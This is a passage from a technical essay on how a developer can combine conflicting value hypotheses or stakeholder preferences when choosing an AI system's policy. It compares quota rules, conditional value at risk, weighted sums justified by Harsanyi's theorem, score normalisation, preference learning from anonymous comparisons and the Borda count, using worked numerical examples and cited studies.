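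The squared excess also differs from the fraction of requirements that a policy violates. In the running example with a threshold of 0.6, C falls short by 0.1 under all five hypotheses, so its average squared shortfall is 0.01. The lottery of 20% A and 80% B falls short only under hypothesis 5, but by 0.48, so its average is about 0.046. C does better on this measure even though it violates all five requirements and the lottery violates only one.

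Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a simpler test for the fraction itself, with a margin for error. Suppose the developer wants to establish, with 95% confidence, that a policy misses at most 10% of requirements by more than 0.1. The developer draws 60 requirements, tests the policy on 35 examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold on all 60. A policy that is worse than the target has at most a 5% chance of passing.

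Good policies can fail this test too. A policy that meets 95% of the requirements and clearly fails the other 5% exceeds a 90% quota, but it would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The developer also has to finalize the policy before drawing the requirements. A developer that uses the failures to improve the policy needs to draw a new set of requirements for the next test.

This approach depends entirely on T. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements from a description of the intended behaviour. They list as an open problem how to stop the generator from sharing blind spots with the system in training.

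### Training on the requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua adapt boosting, a machine-learning technique that trains a series of models, each focused on what the earlier ones did badly. Minimising the average loss over all requirements would again let a surplus on some requirements offset failure on others. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Give all n training requirements equal weight.
2. Train a model to minimise the weighted average loss.
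3. Test the model on fresh examples of each requirement. Multiply each requirement's weight by e^(η × (observed loss − threshold)), where η sets the size of the adjustment, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for B rounds, then deploy a lottery that picks one of the B models with equal probability.

If the models keep missing a requirement, its weight grows until the next round of training has to address it. With suitable settings, the final lottery meets every training requirement with probability at least 1 − δ after 32 ln((n + 1)/δ) ÷ ρ² rounds, where ρ measures how much slack the problem leaves. For 100 requirements, a ρ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to 24,355 rounds, and each round trains a model. Nobody could train a large language model that many times, but the theorem gives only an upper bound on the rounds needed, and a practical version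 might need far fewer.

The theorem also assumes that a single policy meets practically every requirement in the population with some margin, and that each round of training comes close to the best weighted average. If the first assumption holds, the requirements do not conflict and the developer could use the unanimity rule. That assumption fails for the hospital and the regulator, because no mixture of the two chatbots can meet both their limits. The validation tests can still check a policy against a quota when requirements conflict, but the training guarantee does not cover that case. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open how many training requirements a developer needs before success on them carries over to new ones.

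As with any lottery, some of the individual models may violate requirements that the lottery meets on average.

### Why the best fraction is hard to find

Once the developer knows every score, the unanimity rule leads to a linear program, but the quota rule doesn't, because two policies can each meet the quota while a mixture of them fails. With the two chatbots, strict shares of 65% and 90% each satisfy two of the three stakeholders, but an intermediate share of 80% gives 0.36% harmful replies and 10% refusals, which satisfies only the safety team.

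The obvious method is to choose which hypotheses to leave out and solve a linear program for the rest. If the quota is four-fifths, there are five possible choices with five hypotheses and about 5 × 10^20 with a hundred.

Choo and colleagues prove that finding the lottery with the most acceptances is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof shows that a fast method would also solve the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains κ points that are all linked to one another. Given any network, Choo and colleagues construct a deployment problem with one option for each point and three kinds of stakeholder:

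- Ceiling stakeholders accept a lottery only if the probability of one particular option is at most 1/κ. Every option has a large group of them.
- Floor stakeholders, one for each option, accept only if its probability is at least 1/κ.
- Link stakeholders, one for each link, accept only if the options at its two ends have a combined probability of at least 2/κ.

Each group of ceiling stakeholders outnumbers all the floor and link stakeholders combined, so the best lottery never gives an option more than 1/κ. At most κ options can then reach exactly 1/κ, and a link stakeholder accepts only if the options at both ends of its link reach 1/κ. The number of acceptances therefore reaches its maximum possible value only if κ points are all linked to one another.

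In an example network of four points, points 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to one another, and point 4 is linked only to point 3. With κ = 3, the construction has 36 ceiling, 4 floor and 4 link stakeholders. A lottery that gives options 1, 2 and 3 a probability of one third each gets 36 + 3 + 3 = 42 acceptances, which is the target. Without the link between points 1 and 2, the construction has 32 ceiling stakeholders and a target of 38, and the best lottery gets only 37 acceptances.

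Choo and colleagues give this result as a reason for focusing on unanimity, and they leave approximate methods for the general case to future work. The difficulty arises when there are many options as well as many stakeholders. With only two chatbots to mix, a developer can try each stakeholder's cut-off in turn and count how many stakeholders accept.

The percentile criterion has a similar problem. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Delage and Mannor showed that optimizing it is NP-hard for general distributions over rewards but manageable if the distribution is Gaussian (a bell curve). In that case every policy's score is also Gaussian, and the level it reaches with 95% probability is its mean minus 1.645 standard deviations. The criterion therefore prefers a policy with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which reaches about 0.52, to one with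 a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which reaches about 0.37. Standard software can find the best policy efficiently. But *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) points out that the developer has to know the reward distribution precisely (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the model of states and actions used above). The Gaussian assumption also fits poorly when there are only a few conflicting hypotheses from different stakeholders.

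A common workaround is to choose in advance a set of models that contains the true one with the desired probability, then maximise the worst score within that set. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023) show in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this can be too cautious. In one of their examples, where the uncertainty is about the environment, the true guarantee at 80% confidence is 0.17, but a standard set gives only 0.025. Behzadian and colleagues get 0.16 in the same example by changing the shape of the set. With the five hypotheses, choosing the set first can also lower the guarantee. A developer that leaves out hypothesis 5 can guarantee 0.7, but one that leaves out any other hypothesis can guarantee at most 0.5.

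### Approval by volume rank

Alamdari and colleagues apply a quota-like rule to the whole polytope of possible policies instead of a short list of finished ones. Under their α-approval rule, a stakeholder approves of a policy if its volume rank is at least α, and the developer chooses the policy with the most approvals. Here α is the threshold, not the quota. With α at 0.9, the earlier toy chatbot would be acceptable under both of its hypotheses, since its volume ranks were 0.967 and 0.977. Using the same α for everyone avoids assuming that a score of 0.6 is equally good under every hypothesis. The rule still depends on how the developer lists the available actions, as all volume ranks do.

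If α is below 1/e, or about 37%, there is always a policy that every stakeholder approves of. By a theorem of Grünbaum's, any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The policy at the polytope's centre of mass therefore does at least as well as about 37% of all policies under any hypothesis. Such a policy is easy to find given a way to compute volumes, but beating about a third of randomly chosen policies is a low standard.

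The problem is NP-hard for α above 7/8. Alamdari and colleagues prove this with a puzzle in which variables must be set to true or false to satisfy as many conditions of the form "x₁ or x₂" as possible. In their construction, a policy makes each variable true with some probability. Each condition has three stakeholders, one for each pair of values that satisfies it, and each stakeholder scores a policy from 0 to 2 by adding the probabilities of their two preferred values. A random policy scores above 1.5 with probability 1/8. A stakeholder who approves only of policies that rank above 7/8 of all policies therefore needs a score above 1.5, which requires both probabilities to be above one half. Rounding every variable to its more likely value then satisfies the condition, so a policy with the most approvals also solves the puzzle. Neither result covers α between 1/e and 7/8.

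At α = 1, stakeholders approve only of policies that are the best possible for them. Unless NP-hard problems have efficient solutions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than a fraction 1/√n of the highest possible number of approvals among n stakeholders. For 10,000 stakeholders, that is roughly 1%.

These are worst cases, and Alamdari and colleagues handle moderate ones with a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each stakeholder i has one variable aᵢ, equal to 1 if the program counts an approval and 0 if not. The program maximises the sum of these variables subject to

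aᵢ × (score needed for a volume rank of α) ≤ score under hypothesis i

Scores run from 0 to 1, so the condition has no effect when aᵢ is 0. Solvers work through the combinations and discard whole groups that cannot beat the best policy found so far. For the inspection problem with 10 stakeholders, all the voting rules that Alamdari and colleagues tried ran in under ten minutes, not counting the time to estimate the volumes. Ten stakeholders have only 1,024 possible combinations of approvals, so this is weak evidence about how the method would scale to thousands of stakeholders.

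The same program works with thresholds on ordinary scores, and a developer can add a fixed quota by requiring the variables to sum to at least a given number. Many policies will often tie. In their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues break ties by choosing the policy with the highest sum of scores. With this tie-break, α-approval becomes the utilitarian sum as α approaches 0.

### Quotas over logical statements

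Computer scientists studying how to merge conflicting beliefs or goals arrived at quotas separately. In *Disjunctive Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis represent each agent's beliefs or goals as a set of logical statements. A possible world makes every basic statement either true or false. A quota operator keeps the worlds that satisfy all the statements of at least k agents, of at least k% of the agents, or of as many agents as possible.

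These operators never select a world that every agent rejects, as long as some agent's goals are achievable. Everaere and colleagues show why this is useful with an example in which several physicians each write a prescription for the same patient, and mixing the prescriptions could be harmful. If two physicians prescribe only drug X and a third prescribes only drug Y, a two-thirds quota selects X alone, and no quota selects both drugs.

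The same property rules out some sensible compromises. In another of their examples, John wants sushi and then a film, while Mary wants risotto and then the theatre. Sushi followed by the theatre might suit them both, but a quota operator excludes it because it doesn't satisfy either list in full. Similarly, when the threshold is 0.6, Policy C gets no credit for doing moderately well under every hypothesis.

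Everaere and colleagues report that quota operators have low complexity for a field whose problems are often NP-hard or worse, and that agents cannot gain by misreporting their goals. The second result doesn't hold for lotteries with thresholds. For example, the lottery of 20% A and 80% B scores exactly 0.6 under hypothesis 4. If a stakeholder who holds hypothesis 4 claims to need 0.7, the developer has to choose B alone, and that stakeholder's score rises to 0.7.

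### The hypotheses that lose out

A quota limits how many hypotheses a policy may fail, but not how badly it may fail them. A policy that matched B under the first four hypotheses and scored 0 under hypothesis 5 would pass a four-fifths quota, just as B does. If the developer applies the same quota to every update, the holders of hypothesis 5 could lose every time, because the quota doesn't compensate for past losses.

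This matters a great deal if hypothesis 5 describes the interests of a group of people who have to use the system, and less if it is probably a mistake. But even a developer that treats the hypotheses as guesses at the truth should hesitate to ignore a one-in-five chance of disaster.

One repair is to add a hard floor, a lower score that the policy must reach under every hypothesis. The developer can also replace the quota with the average score over the fraction of hypotheses under which the policy scores lowest. This average is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Value at risk is another name for the percentile itself. With five hypotheses and a fraction of 40%, CVaR is the average of the two lowest scores. The table compares the results for the running example, with ties broken by the highest sum.

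| Rule | Choice | Hyp. 1–3 | Hyp. 4 | Hyp. 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.6 under four fifths | 20% A, 80% B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 3.00 |
| The same, with a floor of 0.2 | 11% A, 67% B, 22% C | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.87 |
| The same, with a floor of 0.3 | 50% B, 50% C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| Highest average of the two lowest scores | C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

The floor is simple and adds only linear conditions to the mixed-integer program. In this example, it raises the score under hypothesis 5 from 0.12 to 0.30, and every lottery in the first three rows still meets the quota. But a floor is a unanimity rule with a lower threshold, so a single hypothesis can again block a lottery. No lottery here meets both the quota and a floor above 0.3.

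CVaR gives credit for every improvement in the tail, and it is easier to compute than a quota. For scores s₁, …, sₙ and a tail fraction β, it is the largest value, over all numbers y, of

y − (sum of max(0, y − sᵢ)) ÷ (βn)

A linear program can maximise this without whole-number variables. Lobo and colleagues note that most reinforcement-learning work with CVaR guards against bad luck within a known environment, rather than against uncertainty about which model is right. The main drawback for value hypotheses is that CVaR averages scores across them, which requires a common scale. A hypothesis with an exaggerated scale can dominate the tail and regain much of its veto. The choice of tail fraction also matters as much as the choice of quota did. Averaging the four lowest scores instead of the two lowest gives 0.6 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.5 for C, so the developer would choose A even though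 it scores only 0.2 under two hypotheses.

### Setting the quota

When the hypotheses are guesses, the quota sets how much risk of being wrong the developer will accept, and the usual 95% is a reasonable starting point. But a 95% quota means little for a short list, because with fewer than twenty equally likely hypotheses it requires acceptable performance under all of them. With five, any quota above 80% does the same.

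When the hypotheses belong to different people, there is no comparable convention, and how the developer expresses the quota matters. An absolute number, such as "at least four", becomes easier to meet as the list grows. A percentage avoids this problem, but entering the same hypothesis twice still changes the percentage that a policy satisfies. Satisfying as many hypotheses as possible always gives an answer, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of support. If the best available policy satisfied only 40% of stakeholders, the developer would have a good reason to build a better one, but would release it anyway under this rule.

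The developer could also work out the best guaranteed score for each fraction and look for a point where including more hypotheses lowers the score sharply. The running example has no such point, since going from three hypotheses to four lowers the score by 0.3 and going from four to five lowers it by another 0.2. A developer that sees these results first could also choose a quota that favors the policy it already prefers. At a threshold of 0.6, for example, A meets a quota of three fifths but not one of four fifths. Committing to a quota before testing the policies prevents this.

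A single quota probably shouldn't cover every requirement. The safety team's cap on harmful replies could be a condition that every policy must meet, while a quota covers criteria about tone or balance, where some disagreement is tolerable. The developer then has to decide which requirements are mandatory and which fall under the quota, and a stakeholder whose requirement falls under the quota can no longer veto a policy that fails it.

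## Adding up or averaging the hypotheses

The utilitarian sum adds up each policy's scores under all the hypotheses and selects the policy with the highest total. The developer can give some hypotheses more weight than others. The sum selects A in the running example because it counts every point, whereas a quota only checks whether a policy clears a threshold.

The sum is also the easiest rule to optimise. Scores are linear in the occupancy measure, so a weighted sum of scores equals the score under one combined reward function, the sum of wᵢ × Rᵢ(s, a). A developer can train on that function as if there were only one hypothesis. The policy never needs to randomise, as with any single reward function.

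### Harsanyi's theorem

The best argument for the sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. By the 1950s many economists had given up on adding utilities, and Abram Bergson had proposed using any function of people's circumstances that matched one's own value judgments. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that a few modest assumptions leave much less freedom than that. In the form that Mongin (1994) gives, the theorem has three premises:

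1. Each individual ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. The planner who chooses for the group also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner (Pareto indifference).

The planner's utility must then have the form

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The proof represents each lottery by the list of its scores under u₁ to uₙ. By the third premise, two lotteries with the same list get the same score from the planner, so the planner's score depends only on the list. When two lotteries are mixed half and half, the first premise puts each entry in the new list halfway between the two original entries, and the second puts the planner's score halfway between its two original scores. The same reasoning holds for any other proportions, and only weighted sums plus a constant behave this way. Pareto indifference alone allows zero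 or negative weights. If the planner must also prefer any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

The first premise adds almost no assumption for a developer, because a value hypothesis written as a reward function already scores lotteries by their average reward. Anyone who rejects the sum therefore has to reject one of the other two premises. The quota rule violates the second, since a mixture of two policies can fail a quota that each policy meets on its own. A planner who maximises expected utility can never rank a mixture below both of the policies in it.

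The theorem does not determine the weights, and the choice of policy depends heavily on them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. The attainable lists of scores form a convex polytope, so a flat surface can rest against it at any point on its outer boundary, and the tilt of that surface gives the weights. In the running example, equal weights select A, a weight of 3 on hypothesis 4 selects B, and a weight of 5 on hypothesis 5 selects C. A developer who accepts Harsanyi's premises but has no view on the weights therefore has not ruled out any of the three.

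### Credences as weights

If the hypotheses are guesses at the truth about values, the developer can weight each one by its credence, the probability the developer assigns to that hypothesis being right. It multiplies each hypothesis's score by this credence and adds up the results. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this rule for moral uncertainty as maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons a moral theory gives for an option.

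The developer in the earlier example gives hypothesis 5 a 40% chance of being right and each of the others 15%. Averaging with these credences selects A, whose expected score is 0.56, against 0.50 for C and 0.46 for B. An 80% quota selected C with the same credences. Averaging selects C only when the credence in hypothesis 5 exceeds 50%, with the rest split evenly among the other hypotheses.

Critch and Russell show that the two readings of the weights are mathematically equivalent. The best policy for a system that serves two people with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is also the best policy for a system that serves only one of them, chosen at the start by a coin that lands on the first with probability 0.7, if the system never directly learns how the coin fell. Besides a credence in each hypothesis, the developer needs to know how large a point under one hypothesis is compared with a point under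 another.

### The problem of units

Tripling every score under hypothesis 4 leaves its ranking of all policies and lotteries unchanged, but it raises A's total to 3.8 and B's to 4.3, so B wins. Doubling the scores would produce a tie at 3.6. Adding a constant to a hypothesis's scores doesn't affect which policy wins, because it raises every policy's total equally. Tripling the scores can change the winner because it has the same effect as tripling the hypothesis's weight.

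Alamdari and colleagues consider this the major shortcoming of the sum. They point out that economists and philosophers have long doubted interpersonal comparison, the practice of measuring one person's gains against another's, and they strongly prefer rules that rescaling cannot affect.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't remove the doubt. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, which is that the theorem's utilities represent preferences and may not measure how well anyone's life goes. Suppose a cautious patient is indifferent between four healthy years for certain and a coin flip between none and sixteen. Utilities of 0, 2 and 4 for none, four and sixteen years represent her preferences correctly, because the coin flip then has an expected utility of 2, the same as four certain years. Harsanyi's planner adds up these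 utilities, but a utilitarian might want to add up the years instead.

Amartya Sen made a criticism of this kind in the 1970s and 1980s. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer it by starting from a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assuming that it extends to a ranking of lotteries that meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem then yields a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. This seems a fair defence, though a critic can reject the assumption that the ranking extends in this way, and the weights remain undetermined.

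### Range and variance normalisation

The usual remedy is to put every hypothesis's scores on a standard scale before adding them. Range normalisation sets the worst option to 0 and the best to 1. Variance normalisation subtracts the average score over the options and divides by the standard deviation, so every hypothesis has the same spread. With either method, rescaling the original scores doesn't change the normalised ones.

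| Total score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Hypothesis 4 tripled | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Range normalised over A, B and C | 3.25 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Variance normalised over A, B and C | 2.20 | −0.33 | −1.87 |

The given scores are already range normalised over all possible policies, as Alamdari and colleagues do. The third row normalises over only the three finished policies, and A wins either way.

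Both methods make a substantive assumption about how much is at stake under each hypothesis. Range normalisation treats the gap between the best and worst option as equally important under every hypothesis. One stakeholder may mildly prefer a warmer tone while another depends on the chatbot for correct drug doses, but their ranges count equally. Variance normalisation treats a typical gap between options as equally important. It gives more influence than range normalisation does to a hypothesis that rates most options about the same and one very differently, because a single outlier increases the standard deviation less than it increases the range.

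These methods also depend on the list of options. The fourth policy from earlier, D, scores 1 under hypothesis 5 and 0.55 under the others. If the developer adds D to the list, A still wins under range normalisation, by 3.11 to 2.0. Suppose the developer then adds a useless policy, E, which scores 0 under hypotheses 1 to 3, 0.2 under hypothesis 4 and 0.1 under hypothesis 5. E does not beat any other policy under any hypothesis, but it widens the range of scores under the first three. This shrinks A's advantage there, and D now wins by 3.35 to 3.11. Under variance normalisation A stays narrowly ahead, but D wins if the developer lists E twice.

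Normalising over every possible policy avoids this dependence on what is on the list, but the scale then depends on the worst conceivable system, which may be irrelevant to any real choice. I doubt any way of normalising is neutral.

### Averaging preferences about heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) shows what an average looks like when an organ-allocation system has to use it. In the study, 26 people from academic communities compared pairs of hypothetical outcomes for the whole US heart-transplant system. In one pair, the outcomes were 9.7 and 10.4 life years gained per donor heart, and they also differed in waiting-list survival, transplant rates, access for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel. After about 40 comparisons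 per person, an algorithm estimated the weight each respondent put on each of the six objectives. The estimates correctly predicted 75.8% of answers to ten further questions, or 80% excluding answers of "too close to call".

Doubling all six of a respondent's weights doesn't change any comparison, so the weights have no natural unit. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore scale each person's list of weights to length 1 (the squares of the weights sum to one) and average the scaled lists. They note that averaging requires some common normalisation, and that making the weights sum to one would also work.

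The two choices describe each individual equally well but produce different averages. Suppose one respondent cares only about life years and another cares equally about all six objectives. If each person's list of weights is scaled to Euclidean length 1, the average puts about 3.4 times as much weight on life years as on any other objective. If each person's weights are scaled to sum to one, the ratio is 7. The ratios differ because scaling to length 1 gives people with broad concerns a larger total weight, up to 2.4 times that of someone with a single concern.

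The mean weights in the study, scaled to sum to one, were 0.37 for life years, 0.28 for waiting-list survival, 0.12 for the overall transplant rate, about 0.1 for each disadvantaged group and 0.04 for distance. Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy on the averaged preferences and simulated it on records from April to December 2019. The policy reached 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Life years gained per donor rose from 4.5 to 10.1, and the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients rose from 58.8% to 66.2%.

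This is good evidence that a developer can collect, average and optimise preferences from start to finish. It is weaker evidence that averaging works better than other rules, because there was little conflict to resolve. The new policy beat the current one on five of the six objectives and did worse only on distance. A policy that gave each heart to the patient who would gain the most life years, and ignored the other five objectives, already reached 92%.

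### Learning the average from anonymous comparisons

Language-model developers seldom have 40 answers from each person. They usually have many comparisons and no record of who made each one. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* whether a developer can use such data to find the policy with the highest average reward when annotators fall into types with different reward functions.

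Shirali and colleagues give a reason to average rewards. Comparisons reveal the differences between one person's rewards but not the zero point, so adding a constant to all of that person's rewards fits the data equally well. Doing so can change which reply is chosen by a rule that maximises the lowest reward or the product of rewards. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums (plus a constant) rank replies the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data.

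The unit comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a gap of 1 means that a person picks the better reply 73% of the time. This is a normalisation too, and it assumes that everyone is equally error-prone, so a careless annotator will look like one with weak preferences.

Even with that assumption, anonymous comparisons aren't enough. In the earlier case, annotators choose reply y over reply z 60% of the time. Perhaps everyone slightly prefers y, by the fitted gap of 0.41. Or perhaps three quarters of them prefer y by 1.39 and choose it 80% of the time, while the other quarter prefer z by 6 and almost always choose it. In the second case, z has the higher average reward, by 0.46. The two populations produce practically the same data, but averaging their rewards leads to opposite policies. Shirali and colleagues prove that with at least two types of annotator and two replies, no method can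 learn the ranking by average reward without information about the annotators.

Standard training can therefore fail to recover the average reward, even with unlimited data. In one example, a third of users assign a reward of 4 to long summaries, 1 to medium ones and 0 to short ones. Another third swap the rewards for long and short, and the rest assign 1 to medium summaries and 0 to the others. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so standard training favours them.

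If the developer knows which pairs of answers came from the same person, it can estimate how much people differ. In the example with y and z, the chance that a person asked twice would choose y both times is 36% if everyone has the same mild preference, but 48% in the divided population. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The correction brings the policy closer to the best average but is only approximate.

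If every type answers every pair, an exact method exists that uses only the pairs on which all types agree. The odds that a person prefers y to z are e raised to that person's reward gap between them, so the odds that all types prefer y, rather than all preferring z, are e raised to the sum of the gaps. That sum is the quantity the developer wants. Discarding every disagreement wastes data, but Shirali and colleagues prove that any exact method of this direct kind must do it when there are more than three types. The practical alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average them, though this requires building and storing all the models.

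In a test with Llama-3-8B, an open language model, and three simulated annotator types who disagreed about response length, the exact method raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. These gains are modest, and the setting was designed to produce conflict. To build the training set, Shirali and colleagues resampled the simulated annotators' answers until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators.

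### Stakeholders who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to each policy's outcomes. Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that fixed weights fail without this assumption. Critch and Russell illustrate the problem with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

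Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy in advance. A robot with fixed weights cannot follow it. Whatever the colour, it splits the cake if the weights are equal and gives everything to one person if that person's weight is above two thirds.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives the general rule that a Pareto-optimal system evaluates each person's utility using that person's own beliefs, and multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability they assigned to what the system has observed. If Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. Giving Alice everything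 then scores 13.5, compared with 10 for splitting. When people share the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal, so the ratio stays constant and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

The shifts can become large. If one stakeholder gave a 60% chance to each of ten successive observations and another gave 50%, the first stakeholder's weight relative to the second's grows about sixfold. A stakeholder who forecasts badly gradually loses influence over the system's values, even if nothing is wrong with that stakeholder's own values.

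It is debatable whether the developer should want this policy. It is better for both Alice and Bob only by their own forecasts, and they cannot both be right. Splitting the cake produces a total utility of 40, while the bet produces 30 whichever colour appears. The result is a strong objection to fixed weights if stakeholders are negotiating a contract and insist on their own beliefs. It is a weaker objection for a developer who can form one view of the facts and use it to evaluate every hypothesis.

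### Sacrificing a minority

The most common moral objection to the sum is that it allows large losses for a few people in exchange for small gains for many. The sum selects A even though A scores only 0.2 under hypotheses 4 and 5. With a thousand stakeholders, a gain of 0.001 for each of 999 would outweigh a loss of 0.9 for the last one.

Utilitarians reply that the sum already counts the minority's loss in full, and that an extra penalty for inequality conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. Suppose two stakeholders score three options (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.49, 0.49). A planner who strongly dislikes inequality ranks the third option above each of the others and, if they maximize expected utility, must also rank it above a coin flip between those two. But both stakeholders prefer the coin flip, which gives each an expected score of 0.5, so the planner would overrule everyone for the sake of equality.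 *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about the values to build into a powerful AI, concludes that we should give up the intuition in favour of an equality term. It suggests that the intuition comes from thinking about how to distribute goods and doesn't apply to utility.

The coin-flip argument is hard to answer if one accepts its premises. A critic can still hold that outcomes matter as well as prospects, because after the flip one person has everything and the other has nothing, perhaps for as long as the system runs.

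The claim that the sum counts every loss in full is easier to challenge, because it holds only if the scores measure how much each person has at stake. Range normalisation removes that information, since someone who would lose their livelihood and someone who would be mildly annoyed both drop from 1 to 0. A developer that normalises because it cannot compare people's stakes therefore can't defend the result by saying that it has weighed those stakes.

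The developer could give vulnerable groups more weight. Shirali and colleagues, who treat the equal average as the natural default, accept that a policymaker might do this to address inequality. But adjusting weights is an imprecise way to reach a compromise. As the weight on hypothesis 5 rises, A has the highest weighted sum until the weight reaches 4, and C has the highest above that. A lottery between A and C, which would give hypothesis 5 between 0.2 and 0.5, is optimal only at a weight of exactly 4, where it ties with both.

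## Treating the hypotheses as voters

Voting rules avoid the problem of units because they use only the order in which each hypothesis ranks the policies, so tripling every score under hypothesis 4 does not change the result. Alamdari and colleagues use voting for this reason.

Rankings are also easier to collect. Most people can say which of two replies they prefer, but few could say whether a reply deserves 0.6 or 0.7. Halpern and colleagues point out that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can describe it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues that if annotators are noisy observers of one truth, it makes sense to estimate that truth statistically, but if they differ in their values, it may be better to choose a rule for its formal properties, such as respecting unanimous preferences.

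*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem among the field's classical impossibility results. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule meets all four of these conditions for every possible set of rankings: (1) it returns a complete collective ranking without cycles, (2) it ranks x above y whenever every voter does, (3) its order of x and y depends only on how the voters order those two, and (4) no single voter always gets their way. Most voting rules give up the third condition. Others return a lottery instead of a ranking. The conflict also disappears if the voters' rankings follow a common pattern, such as distance from each voter's favourite point on a line from permissive to strict, or if the developer has scores that it can compare between voters.

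### The Borda count

Under the Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Hypotheses 1 to 3 rank the policies A, B, C, from best to worst. Hypothesis 4 ranks them B, C, A, and hypothesis 5 ranks them C, A, B.

| Policy | Points from each of hyps. 1–3 | Points from hyp. 4 | Points from hyp. 5 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
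| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A wins, and it also beats each rival head to head, by four hypotheses to one against B and by three to two against C. The two tests can disagree. If hypothesis 5 ranked the policies as hypothesis 4 does, B would win the Borda count by 7 points to A's 6, although three of the five hypotheses would still put A first. B would win because no hypothesis puts it last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broad acceptability over narrower majorities. They also report the classic complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

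The Borda count depends on which options are on the list. Adding policy D from earlier, which scores 1 under hypothesis 5 and 0.55 under the others, produces totals of 10 for A, 9 for B, 8 for D and 3 for C. Every hypothesis still orders A and B as before, but A's lead over B falls from two points to one because D falls between B and A under hypothesis 4, which gives B an extra point. The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's third condition, and anyone who can add near-copies of an option to the list can exploit this.

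### Borda over every possible policy

Alamdari and colleagues extend the count from a short list to the whole polytope. Instead of counting the options that a hypothesis ranks lower, they use the policy's volume rank, and choose the policy with the largest total:

F₁(score under hypothesis 1) + … + Fₙ(score under hypothesis n)

In the toy chatbot example, the Borda rule and adding up scores select different policies. Suppose a strict hypothesis keeps the earlier scoring, which deducts 10 points for a risky answer, and an open hypothesis gives 1 point for any answer. Both favour answering every harmless request, so they disagree only about the share x of risky requests to answer. The volume rank is 1 − x²/1.8 under the strict hypothesis (for x up to 0.9) and 1 − (1 − x)²/18 under the open one. Their sum is highest at x = 1/11, so the Borda policy answers about 9% of risky requests. Adding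 the scores, with or without range normalisation, selects a policy that refuses every risky request.

The first few risky answers barely lower the policy's rank under the strict hypothesis, because very few policies score so close to the best one. The small drop doesn't reflect how much harm those answers do. With volume ranks, the developer doesn't have to choose units, but the ranks measure how many policies are worse rather than how bad an outcome is.

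Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding the Borda winner over a polytope is NP-hard, but the question is still open. As a policy's score rises, its volume rank climbs slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again, and maximising a sum of such S-shaped curves over a convex region is NP-hard in general. The problem is easy if the best policy lies past the steepest point of the curve under every hypothesis, because the curves flatten out there and standard convex optimisation can find the policy.

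For other cases they give a mixed-integer program. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into steps of size ε and creates a variable a(i, k), equal to 0 or 1, for each hypothesis i and step k. The program maximises the sum of

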